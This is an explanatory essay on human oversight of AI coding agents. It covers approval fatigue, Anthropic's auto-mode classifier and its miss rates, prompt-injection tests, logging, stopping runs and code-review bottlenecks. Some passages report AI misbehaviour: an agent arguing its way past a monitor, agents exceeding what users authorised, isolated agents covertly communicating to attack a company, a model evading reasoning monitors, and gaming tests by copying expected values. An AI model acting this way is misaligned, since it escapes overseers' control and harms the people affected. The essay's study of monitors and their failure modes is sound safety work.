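Without such rules, a person can quickly have too many actions to approve. Suppose the shop runs ten agents in parallel, each takes 300 actions, and the harness refers 5% of the actions to a person. That makes 150 requests, which would take two and a half hours to review at a minute each. If each run would otherwise take an hour, one person who did nothing else could keep up with only four runs. Spending ten seconds on each request would cut the total to 25 minutes, but ten seconds is rarely enough to work out what an unfamiliar command will delete.

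According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of these requests are harmless, so the figure doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may think harder about a plan than about yet another command because the plan comes before the work and describes all of it.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do it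 by watching and stepping in.

This is plausible, though the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because users already had what they needed. The study compares newer users with people who kept using the product, and those who stayed may have been different from the start. It also doesn't show whether users interrupted when it mattered.

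Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where a mistake is presumably harder to notice. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, but at that rate a run of 300 actions would include two or three. Claude classified each action separately, without information about whether a person reviewed the work later.

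### Approval by another model

A harness can have a second model make most of these decisions, which Claude Code calls auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions launched by scripts still started with manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system checks an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without a check, because version control can restore an earlier copy. A classifier, here a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which errs towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged.

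The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't get an action approved by arguing for it, which is roughly how Claude Opus 4.1 got past a monitor in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. Instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier either. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks for human input, or ends the run if nobody is available.

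Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode. The first three rows below describe the March 2026 version, and the last describes the August version.

| What Anthropic tested | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Allowed 5.7% |
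| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Allowed 11% |

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 12 of the 3,000 actions in the shop's ten runs would be wrongly blocked, and the agents could recover from most of these blocks without help. The quick filter alone let through only 6.6% of the 52 unwanted actions, but it would wrongly block about 255 of the 3,000 actions. Anthropic chose to let through more unwanted actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

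The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to help, but it comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't clearly permit it to overwrite the project's history.

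The last row comes from a comparison with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and, at one point in each, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused only 6, so requiring both approvals would have reduced the misses to 110.

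People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the shop's example, two-thirds of the 150 requests would come after that point.

These testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a shop whose customer database is at stake. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading routine requests, but it doesn't show how well a careful engineer would review three important ones. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when users let it run longer, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

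Anthropic's evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, an outside company it hired, tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on any model succeeded. If repeated attempts at the same attack tend to end the same way, each model's results are closer to 72 independent tests, which would support a success rate below about 4%. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with no approval step, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

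Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation. He describes a project whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests. The command would look routine even if the program secretly sent out data, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

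Unclear permission seems to be much harder to judge than obvious danger. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which auto mode reportedly missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of these were file edits within the project, which the classifier doesn't check. This is a second-hand account of a test designed to be difficult, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but it suggests that the 11% for clearly dangerous commands is too optimistic for vague instructions.

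The harness can also undo some mistakes. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the harness rolls back a command that the approver blocks and gives the agent the reason. Rollback works for files in a sandbox, but not for effects outside it.

### What to log

When something goes wrong, the shop needs to reconstruct what happened. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after an agent misbehaves, including which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. To answer them, the shop needs a log of more than the conversation. For each action, the log should include the time, the agent and model version, the tool and its inputs, the result, the credential used and who or what approved the action.

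For instance, a list of commands might show that the payment agent made a trial purchase, but only the credential would show whether the purchase used the provider's test mode or charged a real card. The harness should also write the log to a place where the agent can't edit it.

### What agents do together

When each agent has its own log, some problems may be visible only after someone combines the logs. Suppose the shop lets each refund agent pay back up to $50 without approval. If ten agents handle messages about the same $500 order, they could refund all of it without any agent breaking the rule. Customer data can leak in a similar way if one agent copies it into a shared folder and another publishes the folder's contents.

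Agents can also coordinate in ways nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later reported that agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate and had together done what none could have done alone.

The shop can limit totals as well as single actions, for example by setting one refund limit per order across all agents. It should also put the records of all agents on one timeline and log everything they share, including folders and stores of downloaded software, because agents can pass messages through any place that one can write to and another can read.

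When an orchestrator delegates work to a subagent, its instruction looks like a user request within the subagent's session, so a classifier given only that session may treat it as authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when one agent hands work to another. It also checks the subagent's actions before the results go back, in case something the subagent read has misled it.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

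Few people have time to read these logs in full. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports one researcher's view that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. But an automatic monitor that reports to a person can again send that person too many requests.

Suppose a company's agents take 30,000 actions a day, three of which are harmful. If a monitor had auto mode's error rates, flagging 0.4% of harmless actions and missing 17% of harmful ones, it would raise about 120 false alarms and catch two or three of the harmful actions. Only about one alarm in 50 would be real, so reviewers might soon dismiss them out of habit. The company could rank the alarms by possible damage, so that reviewers see an unexpected deletion of customer records before an unusual search.

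A monitor can also read the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. If the agent writes that it will make the tests pass by copying the expected values, the monitor can flag this before the agent edits any code. This works only if the agent writes down the reasoning that leads to its actions.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model through its written reasoning had become less dependable. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as The Stack quotes it, describes "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. According to Axios, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that OpenAI didn't intend this.

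OpenAI says that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning, but bases this largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. This doesn't mean that Astra misbehaves more. In OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But a clean-looking explanation now gives customers weaker evidence that a run was sound. Checks on actions still work when a model hides its reasons, and reasoning can still reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless, so it makes sense to monitor both.

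### Who can stop a run

Someone has to be able to stop the agents while they are working. For the shop, that should be a named person who is available whenever agents can affect customers, including at night. Closing an agent's window may leave other agents, scheduled jobs and half-finished commands running, so the stop control should halt the agents and everything they have started, and cancel their credentials.

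Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If it has changed half the records in a database, the shop may be left with records in two incompatible formats. Long tasks therefore need safe stopping points, such as after each complete batch of records. The shop should try the stop control on a test run before relying on it.

### Who reviews the result

Someone also has to review the finished work, and agents can produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

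| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automatic review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The company's total rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

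Only part of the increase came from AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the whole company was changing at the same time. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.46 times. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on spending for the tools.

They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and they describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a footnote shows it falling from 91% to 85%. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate includes only faults that someone notices and fixes by undoing the change. If a double-click made the payment client charge twice, the shop might not find out for weeks, and would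 then probably repair the code instead of reverting the change.

Other figures don't settle the question. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code, but that test didn't show whether the fix was to the same code. None of these measures covers service failures or how hard the code will be to change later.

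Reduced review also occurs outside companies with targets. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Of these AI-assisted pull requests, those from people who didn't own the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI.

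Reviewing is one reason why more code doesn't produce a similar increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared AI users with similar developers in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Coding activity, measured in saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. According to MIT Sloan's account of September 2026, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

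In IT Brew's figures for agents that work alongside the developer, the gains shrink even more steeply, from 741% more lines of code to 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, because AI is a poor substitute for the work people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 2.5%.

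Such a bottleneck can sharply limit the gains from faster coding. Suppose a release takes three days of coding and seven of deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding speed rises by 180%, to 2.8 times its original rate, the release takes just over eight days instead of ten, so the team can produce about 24% more releases. Even instant coding would raise output by only 43%.

The number of releases doesn't measure quality either. A release may contain one correction or a year's work, and if releases increase less than code does, reviewers may be rejecting bad code or good code may be waiting in a queue. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use didn't. The additional apps apparently attracted little extra use overall, which is some evidence about their value but doesn't show that they were faulty.

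### Who answers for the result

An agent can't be held to account for its work. If the payment client charges customers twice, they will complain to the shop. The shop may be able to recover its losses from the agent's supplier, depending on their contract and local law. Within the shop, whoever approves the code for release should be able to explain why. They also need the authority to refuse and enough time to review the code, because an approval means little if the reviewer had 149 other requests that morning.

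The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may trust the output too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

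These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

An agent that writes the payment client would not normally count as high-risk, but one that assesses which customers can afford to pay in instalments probably would. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action a high-risk agent takes, but a company whose overseer approved 97% of requests after a glance might struggle to argue that the oversight was effective.

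### More automatic checks or slower work

The case for more automatic checking is that people are bad at checking. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands and got worse as the session went on, while the classifier's performance didn't depend on session length. Automatic reviewers can read every change, and He and colleagues saw no sudden rise in reverts as these reviewers took over. Without such checks, a company that produces three times as many changes needs about three times as much human review.

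But a reviewing model may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, and neither model can check a requirement that the shop never wrote down. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automatic reviewers. A company that stops reading its code may also have nobody who understands it well enough to repair it in an emergency.

The same bottleneck is also an argument for slower work. If tripling code output yields 30% more releases, a company that produces code more slowly may lose little. Smaller batches give reviewers time to question a design, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their judgement when they have something substantial to consider. But slower work can also delay urgent fixes, and a fix for a fault that stops customers from paying shouldn't wait a week for careful review.

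He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. For the shop, changes to the wording of help pages could go in after automatic checks, while anything that affects charges or refunds should wait for a person to review it.

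The number of agents should then depend on how much that person can review. Suppose the shop's payments engineer can read six changes carefully in a day and the agents produce 15. After ten working days, 90 changes will be waiting. The shop can let automatic checks approve nine of the 15, if that many are low-risk, or it can run fewer agents. If it does neither, the engineer can keep up only by reviewing each change in 60% less time, including changes to the code that charges customers' cards.
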